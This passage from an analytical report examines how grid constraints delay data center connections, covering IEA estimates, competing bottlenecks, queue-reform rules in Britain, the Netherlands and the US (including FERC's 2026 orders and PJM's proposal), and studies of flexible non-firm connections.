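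Malaysia shows that a fast-growing market need not be slow to connect data centers. In 2023 Tenaga Nasional opened a "green lane" for data centers, which was meant to cut the time to supply a site from about three years to one. The one-year timeline is a target for new supply equipment, and the utility may find it harder to meet once data centers have used up the spare capacity. Most of the country's new data centers are in the state of Johor, next to Singapore, which is short of land and power. BloombergNEF says that some emerging markets offer relatively fast grid access but still rely heavily on coal, so quick connections there can increase coal use unless cleaner plants come online at the same pace.

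BloombergNEF concludes that most policies for speeding up grid connections are so new that it is not yet clear how long a data center now takes to connect.

### The one-fifth estimate

In April 2025, the IEA estimated in *Energy and AI* that grid constraints could delay around 20% of the data center capacity that companies plan to build worldwide by 2030. It examined congestion, grid policies and connection times in the places where data centers are planned, then developed several scenarios for how much capacity might connect late.

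The share of planned data center capacity at risk of delay depends on how much is in congested places and how much of that will connect late. If 40% of planned capacity were in congested places and half of that connected late, 20% of the total would be at risk. That share would be 12% if 30% of the congested capacity were late, and 28% if 70% were. These percentages are illustrative because the IEA's published explanation doesn't give its own. The data behind the IEA's *Global data centre capacity additions in the Base Case* (2025), the chart that accompanies the estimate, aren't available for download, so outsiders can't check which regions affect the result most.

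The IEA's explanation of its method applies the 20% estimate to capacity, but its summary of the same report applies it to projects. The two shares can differ widely. If two 500 MW projects are late and eight 50 MW projects are on time, the delay affects 20% of the projects but 71% of the capacity. Capacity is the safer reading because both the method and the chart use it.

According to the summary, the delays could occur "unless these risks are addressed", and a delayed site might still open later, for example in 2031 instead of 2029. Even if none of the delayed fifth opened by 2030, the effect on data centers' total consumption worldwide would be moderate. If consumption fell in proportion to capacity, the loss would be a fifth of the 465 TWh growth that the IEA expects, or 93 TWh. That is about 10% of its forecast for 2030, though a delay could ruin a company whose only site was in Dublin.

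This 20% refers to projects that connect late, whereas the IEA's similar US figure is the share of data center requests that become projects.

The IEA doesn't appear to have revised the estimate in 2026. *Electricity 2026* gives the size of the queue, which can't be converted into a share of data centers at risk. The executive summary of *Key questions on energy and AI*, the IEA's 2026 follow-up to *Energy and AI*, gives no new percentage, though it reports that bottlenecks in energy supply chains and advanced chip manufacturing have tightened. Press coverage of the agency's flagship report, *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, doesn't give one either. But an article on a Chinese finance site, 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), reports a stronger warning that in some of the main growth markets, planned data centers would need more power than the area's current peak demand if developers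 built them all.

Because bottlenecks have tightened, the share at risk may now be above 20%. But the IEA hasn't lowered its demand forecast. In *World Energy Outlook 2026*, the IEA forecasts that data centers will use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, double the current level, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). That figure is for the Stated Policies Scenario, as Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) notes, and is slightly higher than the 950 TWh the agency forecast earlier in the year. Rounding may explain some of the difference. The IEA evidently still expects most of the planned growth to get power.

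### How much developers built anyway

Data centers' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, to 485 TWh, and use at AI-focused sites grew by 50%, according to the IEA. The overall increase was about 70 TWh, equal to an extra 8 GW of constant demand. If new sites used half of their connected capacity, as AEMO expects of mature sites in Australia, 8 GW of demand would correspond to 16 GW of connections. Some of the growth came from older sites that were filling up, though, so 16 GW isn't a measurement of the capacity that opened in 2025.

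There is no full-year consumption figure for 2026 yet, but satellite images suggest that building sped up. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, the IEA reported that capacity at the AI sites it tracks had more than tripled in 18 months. By November, 金融界 was reporting a tenfold increase in two years. The first rate is roughly a doubling every year, and the second is more than a tripling. The acceleration is uncertain because the IEA may have added sites to its list between the two reports. Fast growth is also easier from a small base, and these sites are only one part of the industry.

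Worldwide investment in data centers reached $565 billion in 2025, according to 金融界, and the IEA expects investors to put in about $4 trillion in total by 2030. Waiting for the grid has clearly not stopped the build-out, but it is harder to establish whether it is the main constraint.

### Is the grid the main constraint?

A data center needs a site, a building, chips and power, and the scarcest of these limits how much capacity can open. Even if the grid is the main constraint today, something else may be the main reason for next year's shortfall. Suppose that in one year chipmakers can equip 12 GW of data centers, builders can finish 11 GW and grids can connect 10 GW. Only 10 GW can open. Another 5 GW of grid connections would add just 1 GW of working data centers, because builders can finish only 11 GW.

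Gillett argues that access to electricity is the primary bottleneck, and that the problem is connecting data centers and power plants to the grid, not a lack of energy. He cites Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who all describe energy as a limit. Their agreement is some evidence, but they aren't neutral. Huang sells chips and benefits if customers blame the power supply, and Altman was speaking to Congress, which can make power easier to get. Gillett's other main evidence, the 55-month wait, is for power plants. It shows that new supply is slow to connect, but it doesn't measure how long data centers wait.

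In November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in because it lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings with power ready for servers. This is direct evidence from a large buyer that chips were not its tightest constraint at the time. But builders as well as utilities may be responsible for the lack of shells.

Developers' willingness to pay for their own power is better evidence than executives' statements. BloombergNEF finds that grid constraints are delaying projects in the United States and Europe, and that developers are planning their own gas-fired plants so they can open sooner. According to the IEA, a reliable on-site gas supply requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center's demand. Companies would probably not take on that expense if they could get a timely grid connection, or if they had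 no chips to install.

Chip supply could also be the main limit on data centers. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, developed over about six months before the IEA published its 2026 report, and the agency expects it to last at least until the end of 2027. If the grid were the only real limit, data centers would have nowhere to use more memory and the shortage should ease, though it could persist for a while because companies order parts long before a site opens. Companies can ship chips to any site with power but can't move spare grid capacity, so a chip shortage limits the worldwide total, while a full substation mainly limits its own area.

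Gas turbines matter most where a region needs new power plants or a developer wants its own. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and the IEA doubts that on-site generation will reliably be faster than a grid connection at scale, because developers may have to wait for a turbine instead. More turbines elsewhere on the grid would not have helped in a place like Loudoun County in 2022, where generation was adequate but the lines were full.

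A transformer shortage can delay both a data center's grid connection and its construction, because utilities need transformers for substations and data centers need them on their own sites. Waits for transformers and cables doubled in three years, according to NS Energy's *Energy and AI key findings from the IEA*, an account of the agency's 2025 report.

Local opposition can stop a project that has everything else it needs. Data Center Watch, a research project run by the security firm 10a Labs, found that opponents blocked $18 billion of US data center projects and delayed $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. Some of those developers may have moved their projects to another town, which would reduce the effect on total capacity. Opposition to new power lines also slows grid expansion.

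The evidence on construction labor is the weakest. Associated Builders and Contractors, a US trade group, estimated that the country's construction industry would need to attract 349,000 additional workers in 2026, but the figure covers every kind of building. Electricians are likely to be the scarcest workers, and utilities compete for them too. The chart of bottlenecks to data center deployment in Kauf's presentation includes gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and advanced chip packaging, but not labor.

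The case that the grid is the main constraint is strongest in places such as Northern Virginia, Dublin and much of the Netherlands, where a developer with money, chips and a building permit may still wait years for power. For the world as a whole in 2026 and 2027, the case for memory chips as the main constraint is at least as strong, because a developer can move a project to a less crowded grid but can't build AI servers without them. The IEA attributes its cautious near-term forecast to bottlenecks across the whole supply chain and sees more room for growth after 2030 if investment relieves them. Chipmakers can probably expand faster than transmission companies, so the grid is likely to become a more important constraint relative to chips.

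## How are the rules for who connects first changing?

System operators in many countries are moving away from first come, first served. The old rule was easy to apply and left little room for favoritism, but it let developers hold a place for years without land, finance or a customer while projects ready to build waited behind them. The new rules rank projects by how ready they are, how much money their developers will put at risk, how they score in a competition or how useful they are to the public. In December 2025 the European Commission issued guidance that encourages EU countries to give priority to projects that are ready. The guidance isn't binding, and national rules still differ widely.

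BloombergNEF's November 2026 review rates each type of policy on how simple it is, how much it burdens developers, whether strong evidence shows that it speeds up connections, and whether it leads to a cleaner power supply. The ratings are analysts' judgments, not the result of comparing connection times with and without each policy. Bloomberg Philanthropies commissioned the review and campaigns against fossil fuels, which helps explain why a cleaner power supply is one of the criteria.

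### Readiness tests

Great Britain has made one of the most drastic changes. Its queue for generation and storage had passed 700 GW, several times what the country could use. Under a reform that Ofgem approved in April 2025, a project gets a confirmed connection date only if it passes a test called Gate 2. To pass, the developer must hold rights to enough land, and a power plant or battery must also fit the government's plan for how much of each technology the country needs by 2030 and 2035. The plan sets regional limits for some technologies. Projects that fail stay at Gate 1, with no confirmed date.

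Suppose three developers want to connect in a region where the national plan has room for 300 MW of solar but no more batteries. The first applied in 2018 to connect a 200 MW solar farm and still has no land. The second applied in 2020 with a 100 MW battery and has a lease. The third applied in 2023 with another 200 MW solar farm and also has a lease. Under the old rule, they would connect in that order. Under Gate 2, only the third gets a connection date. The second is also ready, but the plan has no room for its battery. Gate 2 therefore selects projects partly for readiness and partly to carry out the national plan.

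In December 2025 the National Energy System Operator announced that about 283 GW of generation and storage had kept a place in the connection queue, including 132 GW with connection dates by 2030. Projects making up more than half of the queue lost their places. It will take years to find out whether the remaining projects connect sooner than they otherwise would have.

Data centers face a weaker test because the government's plan sets no limits for demand. They mainly have to show that they have land, and an option to buy a field costs very little compared with a data center. The tripling of Britain's demand queue suggests that a land requirement alone won't shrink the queue to a realistic size, although it happened before the test took effect and so isn't evidence that the test fails.

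BloombergNEF finds that readiness tests are easy to introduce and place little burden on credible developers, but that there is minimal evidence on whether strict tests speed up connections.

They can also exclude serious projects over paperwork. PJM Interconnection, the largest US system operator, covers all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois. In April 2026 the nuclear developer Oklo asked it to study a 750 MW project. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*, PJM listed six deficiencies in May and raised five more possible ones in June, including a failure to resubmit a modeling report and checklist. It removed the project from the study round in August. Oklo said it had fixed the original six in time. FERC rejected Oklo's complaint in September because the company hadn't shown that PJM broke its own rules. Deadlines only work if operators enforce them, but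 a missing checklist is weak evidence about whether a company can build a reactor.

### Deposits and fees

Deposits and fees on each request give developers a reason to file fewer. ComEd, Exelon's utility in the Chicago area, asks for a $1 million deposit with a large-load request. Amprion, in Germany, charges a €50,000 processing fee.

These amounts are small compared with the projects. Suppose a company plans a 300 MW data center that will cost $3 billion, excluding chips, and files requests for five possible sites. At $1 million each, the deposits come to $5 million, or 0.17% of the cost. If the utilities refund the deposits for the four sites it drops, the company loses only the interest, about $400,000 a year at 8% on the full $5 million. Opening a few months earlier would easily be worth that. A speculator who has no tenant and hopes to sell a place in the queue must raise the same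 $1 million per site without the backing of a $3 billion project. A flat deposit therefore deters speculators more than it deters large companies from filing duplicate requests.

It also works against small developers, who may have a good site but little cash. Operators can reduce this problem by asking for more money as a project advances, so that a developer pays little before it knows what the connection will cost. FERC commissioner David Rosner supports this approach for large loads, saying in *Commissioner Rosner's Remarks* (2026) that "escalating readiness requirements" for each phase of a study would deter speculative and duplicate requests.

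Even a small fee can clear out projects that nobody is working on, because the developer has to decide whether to pay it. Amprion found that developers were no longer pursuing 65% of its battery projects, which fits this explanation, although some developers may have given up before the fee existed.

The best evidence for financial commitments comes from Ohio. BloombergNEF reports that Ohio Power's pipeline of requests fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW after the utility introduced a tariff that commits large loads to minimum payments. The drop is good evidence that the tariff filters requests, but it doesn't show how much of the lost capacity came from phantom requests or whether the remaining 13 GW will connect any sooner. Some developers may have moved their requests to a utility with easier terms, which would lengthen the queue there.

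### Batch studies

When utilities study large loads separately, they can promise the same spare capacity more than once. Suppose three 400 MW data centers apply to different utilities in Texas, and all depend on a transmission line with room for 600 MW. If each utility models only its own applicant, each will find enough room. The 600 MW shortfall appears only in a model that includes all 1,200 MW.

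ERCOT's Batch Zero is meant to solve this problem. It starts with requests that had already made progress under the old rules. In the example, ERCOT could offer each data center 200 MW now and the other 200 MW when a new line opens, which it can't do when it studies each request separately.

Batches also have drawbacks. A developer who misses the cutoff has to wait for the next round, even if its project is small and ready. A large withdrawal can also change the results for everyone in the batch, so the conditions for entering it matter a great deal.

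Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, sets some of these conditions for new customers of 75 MW or more. They must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the site and disclose whether they are pursuing a similar request elsewhere in the state. The law also lets the grid operator cut power to newer large loads in an emergency. The disclosure rule deals with duplicates more directly than a deposit does, but it doesn't cover requests outside Texas. The minimum fee is modest, at 10 cents per kilowatt for a 1 GW campus.

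The growth of ERCOT's queue in 2025 isn't a fair test of the law, because state regulators were still writing the detailed rules.

### Auctions and tenders

When many applicants want the same capacity, the operator or government can hold a competition. The IEA lists grid capacity auctions among the measures that could direct scarce capacity to the "highest-value and most deliverable projects". In practice, few of these competitions are ordinary auctions. According to BloombergNEF, Spain ranks applications by sustainability criteria, Singapore requires data centers to meet national strategic objectives, and German grid operators give more weight to maturity and technical readiness. None of the three considers price, though the French power company EDF does in its tender for data center sites.

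The choice of criteria can decide who gets connected. Suppose a Spanish substation has 100 MW of free capacity. A steelmaker wants it to replace a gas furnace with an electric one, and a data center company wants it for a new site and would pay €10 million more. The data center company would win a price auction, but the steelmaker would probably win if projects were ranked by avoided emissions.

Officials can judge a price auction quickly, and it raises money that could pay for grid upgrades, but it favors rich industries. Technology companies can outbid most factories and hospitals. A ranking by sustainability avoids that, but officials have to compare very different benefits, and applicants have an incentive to promise more than they will deliver. Such a ranking needs checks after projects open, with penalties large enough to deter overpromising.

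### Priority by public value

Since 2024, the Dutch regulator, the Authority for Consumers and Markets, has let network operators in congested areas prioritize three categories of applicants. The first is users that relieve congestion, such as batteries that charge when the lines have room and discharge when they are full. The second is security and emergency services, and the third is basic needs such as housing and schools. Ordinary businesses, including data centers, come after all three.

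Suppose 10 MW becomes free at a Dutch substation where four applicants are waiting. In order of application, they are a 10 MW data center, a 1 MW bakery, a 6 MW housing development and a 4 MW hospital. The data center gets all 10 MW under first come, first served. Under the priority rules, the hospital and the housing development get it instead, while the data center and the bakery keep waiting. The total connected is 10 MW either way. Of the priority categories, only the one for projects that relieve congestion can raise that total, because a well-placed battery makes room for other users.

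If priority applicants keep arriving, an ordinary business such as a bakery may never reach the front of the queue. Its owner can do little about this, whereas a developer who fails a readiness test can at least secure land.

Data centers can be near the back of the line in the Netherlands, but Britain has made almost the opposite choice. Its government has designated several AI Growth Zones, where it promises developers quicker planning decisions and grid connections. The right priorities depend on how much a country's voters value AI, housing and industry, so engineers can't settle them. That makes priority lists a natural target for lobbying. First come, first served is also a political choice, since it favors applicants who had the money and foresight to apply early.

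Where a government puts such a zone matters as much as the priority it grants. A zone near an underused line or a closed power plant can connect data centers without delaying anyone else, but if the local substation is full, the zone gets power sooner only by making others wait longer.

### Faster paths for large loads

Some operators have kept their main queue and added a separate route for data centers. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP) has gone furthest among the operators FERC regulates. According to Troutman Energy Report, FERC approved SPP's study process for "High Impact Large Loads" on January 14, 2026. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) describes the process as designed to support a connection decision within 90 days.

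A developer can also bring a power plant. SPP then studies the plant assuming its output will match the nearby data center's forecast hourly demand. Suppose a 500 MW gas plant serves a 500 MW data center two substations away. If SPP assumed the plant would send its full output across the region, it might find overloaded lines hundreds of kilometers away. Most of those overloads, and the upgrades needed to fix them, drop out of the study when SPP assumes the plant never produces more than the data center uses.

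The 90 days cover only the decision, and the data center may still have to wait for new lines, so in June 2026 FERC approved another SPP service to cover that wait. Orrick reports that this service lets large loads use non-firm transmission for up to seven years while crews build the upgrades needed for a firm connection.

California's Rule 30 sets standard terms for customers that want to connect to the transmission grid of Pacific Gas and Electric, the main utility in the north of the state. Previously, the utility negotiated terms with each customer, and state regulators had to approve them. For applicants that pay upfront for the equipment, the rule cuts a process of 18 to 22 months to about 2 to 5 months. Building a substation usually takes longer than that, so most of the time saved must come from negotiation and approval.

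Upfront payment raises the same objection as deposits, on a larger scale. A technology company can advance tens of millions of dollars for a substation more easily than a food-processing company can. But the utility doesn't have to raise the money itself or risk building equipment for a customer that never arrives, so it can reasonably move faster.

### The US federal case

SPP's approach has become a model for federal policy. On October 23, 2025, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider new rules for large loads, including nationwide standards for connection procedures and agreements. According to Utility Dive, the proposal had 14 principles, including that new loads should pay for all the network upgrades they cause. The Energy Department asked for a final rule by April 30, 2026.

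FERC didn't produce one. In April it issued FERC's *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026), which listed its recent decisions on large loads and promised more. Then, on June 18, it sent separate orders to the six regional operators it regulates. FERC gave the operators 60 days to explain why their existing rules were adequate or to propose changes. It wanted them to address five areas:

- efficient applications and studies for large loads
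- clear information about transmission costs, and protection for other transmission customers
- data centers that share a site with a power plant
- new types of service for flexible large loads
- studies of power plants that serve a large load nearby

The order to PJM shows why FERC was in a hurry. PJM expected peak demand to grow by 32 GW from 2024 to 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW. In its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC found that PJM's tariff, which sets the terms for using its grid, appeared to be unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory. FERC also suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at a single site, connected at more than 69 kilovolts and not sharing its connection with a power plant. The orders let each region choose its own definition.

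FERC did less than the Energy Department had asked for but put the operators on a "short leash", according to Sorg and Paullin's *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026) points out that the orders don't change FERC's standard national tariff. They also don't bind utilities outside the six regions, including those in much of the Southeast and the West. FERC only encouraged those utilities to propose similar changes, according to RMI, an energy research organization. White & Case, a law firm, notes that FERC kept the wider rulemaking open so it could act there later. Most of Texas is outside FERC's reach because ERCOT's grid is largely separate from those of other states.

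### Who has authority over a data center's connection?

The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, and leaves retail sales and the siting of power plants to the states. A data center that connects directly to a high-voltage line does not fit neatly into this division, because it is usually a retail customer of the local utility but its demand can overload lines in the next state. White & Case reports that the Energy Department claimed federal jurisdiction over such connections.

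Many states disagreed. New Project Media's *State regulators fire initial salvos against FERC rulemaking over large-load interconnection* describes objections from regulators in Georgia, Arkansas and North Carolina, who warned that a federal rule could override state authority and disrupt existing procedures. Latitude Media's *What's in FERC's large load interconnection docket* reports that large technology companies largely sided with the states on jurisdiction. Meta argued that a detailed standard rule could slow connections if it ignored regional differences. According to Utility Dive, a data center trade group welcomed a more uniform process, though many of the roughly 150 comments were critical of a larger role for FERC.

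The case for federal rules is strongest where one state's choices affect another's grid. If Virginia connects data centers quickly and the new demand requires a line through Maryland, Maryland's regulators can't fix the problem alone. State control is easiest to justify for retail rates and local planning, where conditions vary and officials answer to the people who pay the bills. A federal rule that stretched FERC's authority would also invite lawsuits, and developers might wait years to learn which rules applied.

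FERC's June orders focus on the transmission service that a utility or other eligible customer takes on behalf of a large load. FERC says the orders do not intrude on the states' authority over power plants or retail sales. It took responsibility for preventing transmission customers from shifting costs onto one another, and left the states to protect retail customers from cost shifts.

On October 9, FERC applied a similar limit to PJM. The operator wanted to put large loads without matching new generation on an interim service under which they could be curtailed. FERC accepted PJM's definition of a large load and a registry to track such loads, but rejected the rest. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* that the commission found the curtailment plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory. FERC had asked operators for new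 services for flexible loads, so it evidently objected to this plan and not to flexibility in general.

### The position in December 2026

The June orders let operators ask for up to 90 more days, according to NASUCA (2026), an association of state consumer advocates. That moved the deadline from mid-August to mid-November. Five of the operators have now submitted proposals, according to *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026). *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) describes PJM's proposal as a single, one-year review of both large loads and power plants, while others focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs.

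PJM's plan is a significant change because the operator has never had a connection queue for large loads. It relies on utilities to report expected large loads for its demand forecast (PJM, 2026). Under its proposal, Fast Energization, PJM would study those loads in the same model as new power plants. It projects that this would cut the study time from two years to one (PJM, 2026). Developers would get a quick initial screening, then face stricter readiness and financial requirements earlier in the process.

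The joint study makes engineering sense. Suppose a 400 MW power plant and a 400 MW data center are due to connect near each other. If they are studied separately, they might each appear to need a grid upgrade, one to carry the plant's power out of the area and another to bring the data center's power in. A joint study can show that the area needs neither, or only a smaller upgrade to keep the data center supplied when the plant is down.

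Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, calls PJM's plan a "mega queue" and argues that it would slow down both new generation and customers' connections, the opposite of what PJM promises. He directs transmission policy at the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, whose members include large power users with an interest in the outcome. His concern is plausible, because if loads and power plants share a study, a wave of data center withdrawals could force PJM to restudy the plants as well. That risk depends largely on whether the stricter entry requirements keep phantom requests out, and there is still little evidence that such requirements work.

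PJM has asked FERC for a 60-day comment period and a decision within 120 days of its November 16 filing. If FERC agrees to that timetable, comments will close in mid-January 2027 and the decision will come by mid-March. Until then, data center developers in PJM's region apply to their local utility under the existing rules.

### Results so far

The table separates what has happened from what operators hope will happen.

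| Rule | Reported result | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Gate 2, Great Britain | About 283 GW of generation and storage kept, from more than 700 GW | Measured |
| Ohio Power's large-load tariff | Pipeline down from more than 30 GW to 13 GW | Measured |
| Amprion's fee | Developers no longer pursuing 65% of battery projects | Measured, but the fee may not be the cause |
| Rule 30, California | Process cut from 18–22 months to about 2–5 | Applies if the customer pays upfront |
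| SPP's large-load study | Decision within 90 days | Design target |
| PJM's Fast Energization | Studies cut from two years to one | Projection, awaiting approval |
| Batch Zero, Texas | No evidence of faster connections yet | – |

Most of the measured figures are for gigawatts removed from queues, and none counts projects that connected sooner. An operator could empty its queue by charging prohibitive application fees, without connecting any project faster. A better measure would be the time from application to full power for projects that get built, compared with similar projects under the old rules. That comparison isn't possible yet for most of these policies, because projects that entered under the new rules are still being studied or built.

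Removing phantom requests can still help real projects. If a substation has 300 MW of spare capacity and 200 MW of it is reserved for a phantom request, canceling that request lets a real 200 MW project connect without an upgrade. The benefit is much smaller if the request was about to lapse anyway, and there is none if the substation was already full of operating customers, as in much of the Netherlands.

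The IEA's estimate reflects this limit. The agency thinks non-firm connections and better technology could make room for 1,200 to 1,600 GW of waiting projects. It also recommends stricter eligibility rules, auctions and faster processing, but it doesn't attribute any of that capacity to them.

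## Can a data center connect sooner if it agrees to cut its use at times?

A data center may be able to connect years sooner if it agrees to cut its use when the grid is full, because engineers size grids for peak demand and most are full for only a small part of the year. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study, compared average and peak demand in 22 US grid areas. From 2016 to 2024, average demand was 43% to 61% of the peak, depending on the area.

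A data center can use that gap only if it has a non-firm connection and cuts back in the few hours when the grid is full. Otherwise, it adds to the peak as well.

### A substation that is full for 90 hours a year

Suppose a substation can carry 1,000 MW after the N-1 check. Existing customers' demand peaks at 950 MW and exceeds 800 MW for 90 hours a year. The operator has room for only 50 MW of new firm load, but a developer wants to connect a 200 MW data center.

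For 8,670 hours a year, existing demand is 800 MW or less and the substation can supply the whole data center. In the other 90 hours, about 1% of the year, it can supply only part of what the data center needs. It has 100 MW left for the data center when existing demand reaches 900 MW, and 50 MW at the peak. The substation can therefore serve the data center if the data center can cut its use by up to 150 MW during those 90 hours.

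The data center gives up less than 1% of its annual consumption, because most of the cuts are smaller than 150 MW. If they average 75 MW, it loses 6,750 MWh a year, or about 0.4% of its consumption. But in the worst hour it has to cut 75% of its demand. A developer needs to know the total hours of cuts, the energy lost and the size of the largest cut. It also needs to know how long each cut lasts, because a four-hour battery could cover 90 separate one-hour cuts but not nine ten-hour cuts.

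The operator may not need to cut the data center's use in all 90 hours. The 1,000 MW limit is what the substation can carry after a transformer fails, and it may carry much more while everything works. If the data center can drop 150 MW quickly enough after a failure, the operator can let it run at full power and cut its use only if a transformer fails during one of those hours. Norris and colleagues point out that some flexible connections would work this way. With such a connection, the operator has to be very sure that the data center will respond.

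The terms can also get worse over time. If existing customers' peak demand grows by 50 MW, the data center must be able to cut all 200 MW, and it will face cuts in more hours.

### What the contract limits, and who is cut first

The IEA sorts non-firm connections by whether the limit is fixed or changes, and by whether the user can foresee the cuts. The simplest kind has a fixed limit. In the example, the data center would get 50 MW all year until the operator finished an upgrade. A time-limited contract might allow 50 MW on summer afternoons and 200 MW at all other times. Under a "dynamic operating envelope", the operator sends a changing limit in advance, perhaps a day ahead. A fully flexible contract lets the operator cut the user's power without sending a limit in advance.

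Contracts that let the grid operator cut a data center's use at short notice make better use of the grid than contracts that schedule the cuts in advance. A schedule has to include every summer afternoon when the grid might be strained, but an operator who can cut at short notice only has to do so when the strain occurs. This makes the cuts harder for the data center to predict, so it may need more batteries.

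Operators also need a rule for which non-firm users to cut first. National Grid in the United Kingdom cuts the most recently connected user first. Other methods spread the cuts evenly over time or start with the users who bid the lowest price to be cut.

Suppose A, B and C each have a 100 MW non-firm connection, joined the grid in that order, and share a line that is 120 MW short. Under National Grid's rule, C loses all of its 100 MW, B loses 20 MW and A loses nothing. If they share the cut equally, each loses 40 MW, but every new user adds to everyone's risk. Although National Grid's rule is harder on C, it protects A and B from extra cuts when new users arrive, so their lenders can estimate the risk.

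C usually gets no compensation for cuts, because it accepted that risk in return for an earlier or cheaper connection. When operators cut a firm user, they generally compensate it and recover the cost from all grid users. If C received the same compensation, other customers would be paying for capacity that C had agreed to do without.

### What the IEA's 750 to 900 GW covers

The IEA estimates that non-firm connections could make room for about 750 to 900 GW of the advanced-stage generation, storage and load projects now waiting worldwide. Data centers make up only about 6% of the queue the IEA counts, so most of the gain would presumably go to solar farms, wind farms and batteries.

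The same report also gives a range of 660 to 860 GW for non-firm connections alone. The IEA attributes another 450 to 700 GW to better grid technology, so the lower range would bring the total to 1,110 to 1,560 GW. The higher range fits the IEA's stated total of 1,200 to 1,600 GW. The difference between the two ranges is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate.

The IEA based its estimate on public statements by system operators, regulators and governments in markets that already use non-firm contracts. It accounted for each power system's characteristics and congestion, then calculated regional and global totals from data on transmission lines and on average and peak demand. The method leaves out voltage, short-circuit limits, substation capacity, and the hourly pattern of generation and demand. In the example above, substation capacity and the hourly pattern of demand determine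 whether the data center can connect. The IEA's range is therefore a rough guide to the size of the opportunity and can't be used to assess a particular site.

Some of the public statements are also about users very different from data centers. The French transmission operator RTE estimated that fixed limits on wind and solar plants had freed 18 GW in four years. A solar farm rarely reaches full output, so it loses little output under a limit slightly below its maximum. A data center runs at a nearly constant level, so a fixed limit below that level would reduce its operations nearly all the time.

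### The Dutch 85% contract

In the Netherlands, the transmission operator, TenneT, has a contract designed for batteries and large customers. It guarantees full capacity 85% of the time and lets TenneT limit the user the other 15%. The user pays no charge for contracted capacity, which can reduce its tariff by up to 50%.

According to the IEA, projects totaling more than 70 GW had applied for such contracts by April 2025. TenneT expects the new rules to free 9 GW, so applicants had requested almost eight times that capacity. Some of the applications were surely phantom requests.

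Fifteen percent of the year is 1,314 hours, or nearly 55 days, though TenneT may not use all the hours it is entitled to. A battery's owner can often charge and discharge at other times, but a data center would need another source of power or a lot of computing work that can wait. Non-firm contracts for data centers will probably have to limit cuts to far fewer hours, as in the 90-hour example.

### The Duke University estimate

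Norris and colleagues estimated how many flexible data centers the existing US power system could serve. They used hourly demand from 22 grid areas that account for 95% of the country's peak. For each area, they set summer and winter ceilings at the highest demand in those seasons over the previous nine years. They then added a constant new load to every hour and counted any demand above the ceiling as use the new load would have to cut. They increased the new load until the cuts reached a chosen share of the electricity it would use in a year without them.

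| Share of the new load's energy cut | New load that fits | Hours with a cut, per year | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

These amounts are large compared with the 210 TWh of growth that the IEA expects from US data centers by 2030, which equals a constant demand of 24 GW. The cuts also look mild, since on average the new load could keep at least half its power in 88% of the affected hours.

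The study treats each area as if all its power plants and customers were at a single point, so it doesn't account for overloaded lines within the area. PJM has room for 18 GW in the 0.5% case, but there may be none in Northern Virginia. Norris and colleagues say their results aren't an accurate estimate of how much load could connect. The results may be too low in one respect, because the study doesn't count the reserve capacity that system operators keep beyond the highest demand they have seen.

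The estimate has been influential. In September 2026, Google, Nvidia and the software company Emerald AI launched an industry group called the AI Energy Management Alliance. The group claims that flexible operation could fit roughly 100 GW onto the existing US grid.

### Why the worst hour matters more than the average

Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (2026) tested this kind of claim in *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom*, using a model of power plants, storage and the lines between 16 US regions. Two of the three work at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body with utility members. The model kept power plants and batteries at their 2024 levels and placed new loads wherever they would need the fewest cuts.

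In the model, 10 GW of new load could connect without any cuts. At 50 GW, the cuts were less than 0.1% of the new loads' annual energy, and no region had more than 20 hours of cuts. But in 14 of the 16 regions, the new loads had to cut more than 90% of their demand in at least one hour. At 100 GW, cuts averaged 146 hours a year over 33 separate events, and the longest event in any region lasted 43 hours.

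This is consistent with the Duke study. In the hour that set each of the study's ceilings, the grid by definition had no room for new load, so a flexible data center would have had to cut all of its use. An average over the year doesn't show that hour. A data center that can cut its demand by half could handle most of the study's events, but the operator would still need new capacity for the rest.

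Location matters just as much. Johnson and colleagues took the 49 GW of data centers that EPRI expects the country to add between 2024 and 2030 and compared their ideal placement with one based on announced projects. The South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia, would get about 13 GW under the companies' plans but less than 4 GW under the ideal placement. With 13 GW and no new power plants, its data centers would face more than 550 hours of cuts a year. Under the ideal placement, the cuts would stay below 0.1% of annual energy in every region.

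Johnson and colleagues consider their figures an upper limit, mainly because the model leaves out lines within each region and uses only one year of weather. But they also assume that no region had spare generating capacity in 2024. If a region did, it could have more room than they estimate.

### Six sites on a real network

Only a model of the local network can show whether a particular data center will fit. In *Flexible Data Centers*, Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues (2025) used one utility's transmission data to test a 500 MW data center at each of six possible sites in PJM's region. Google funded the study and reviewed it before publication.

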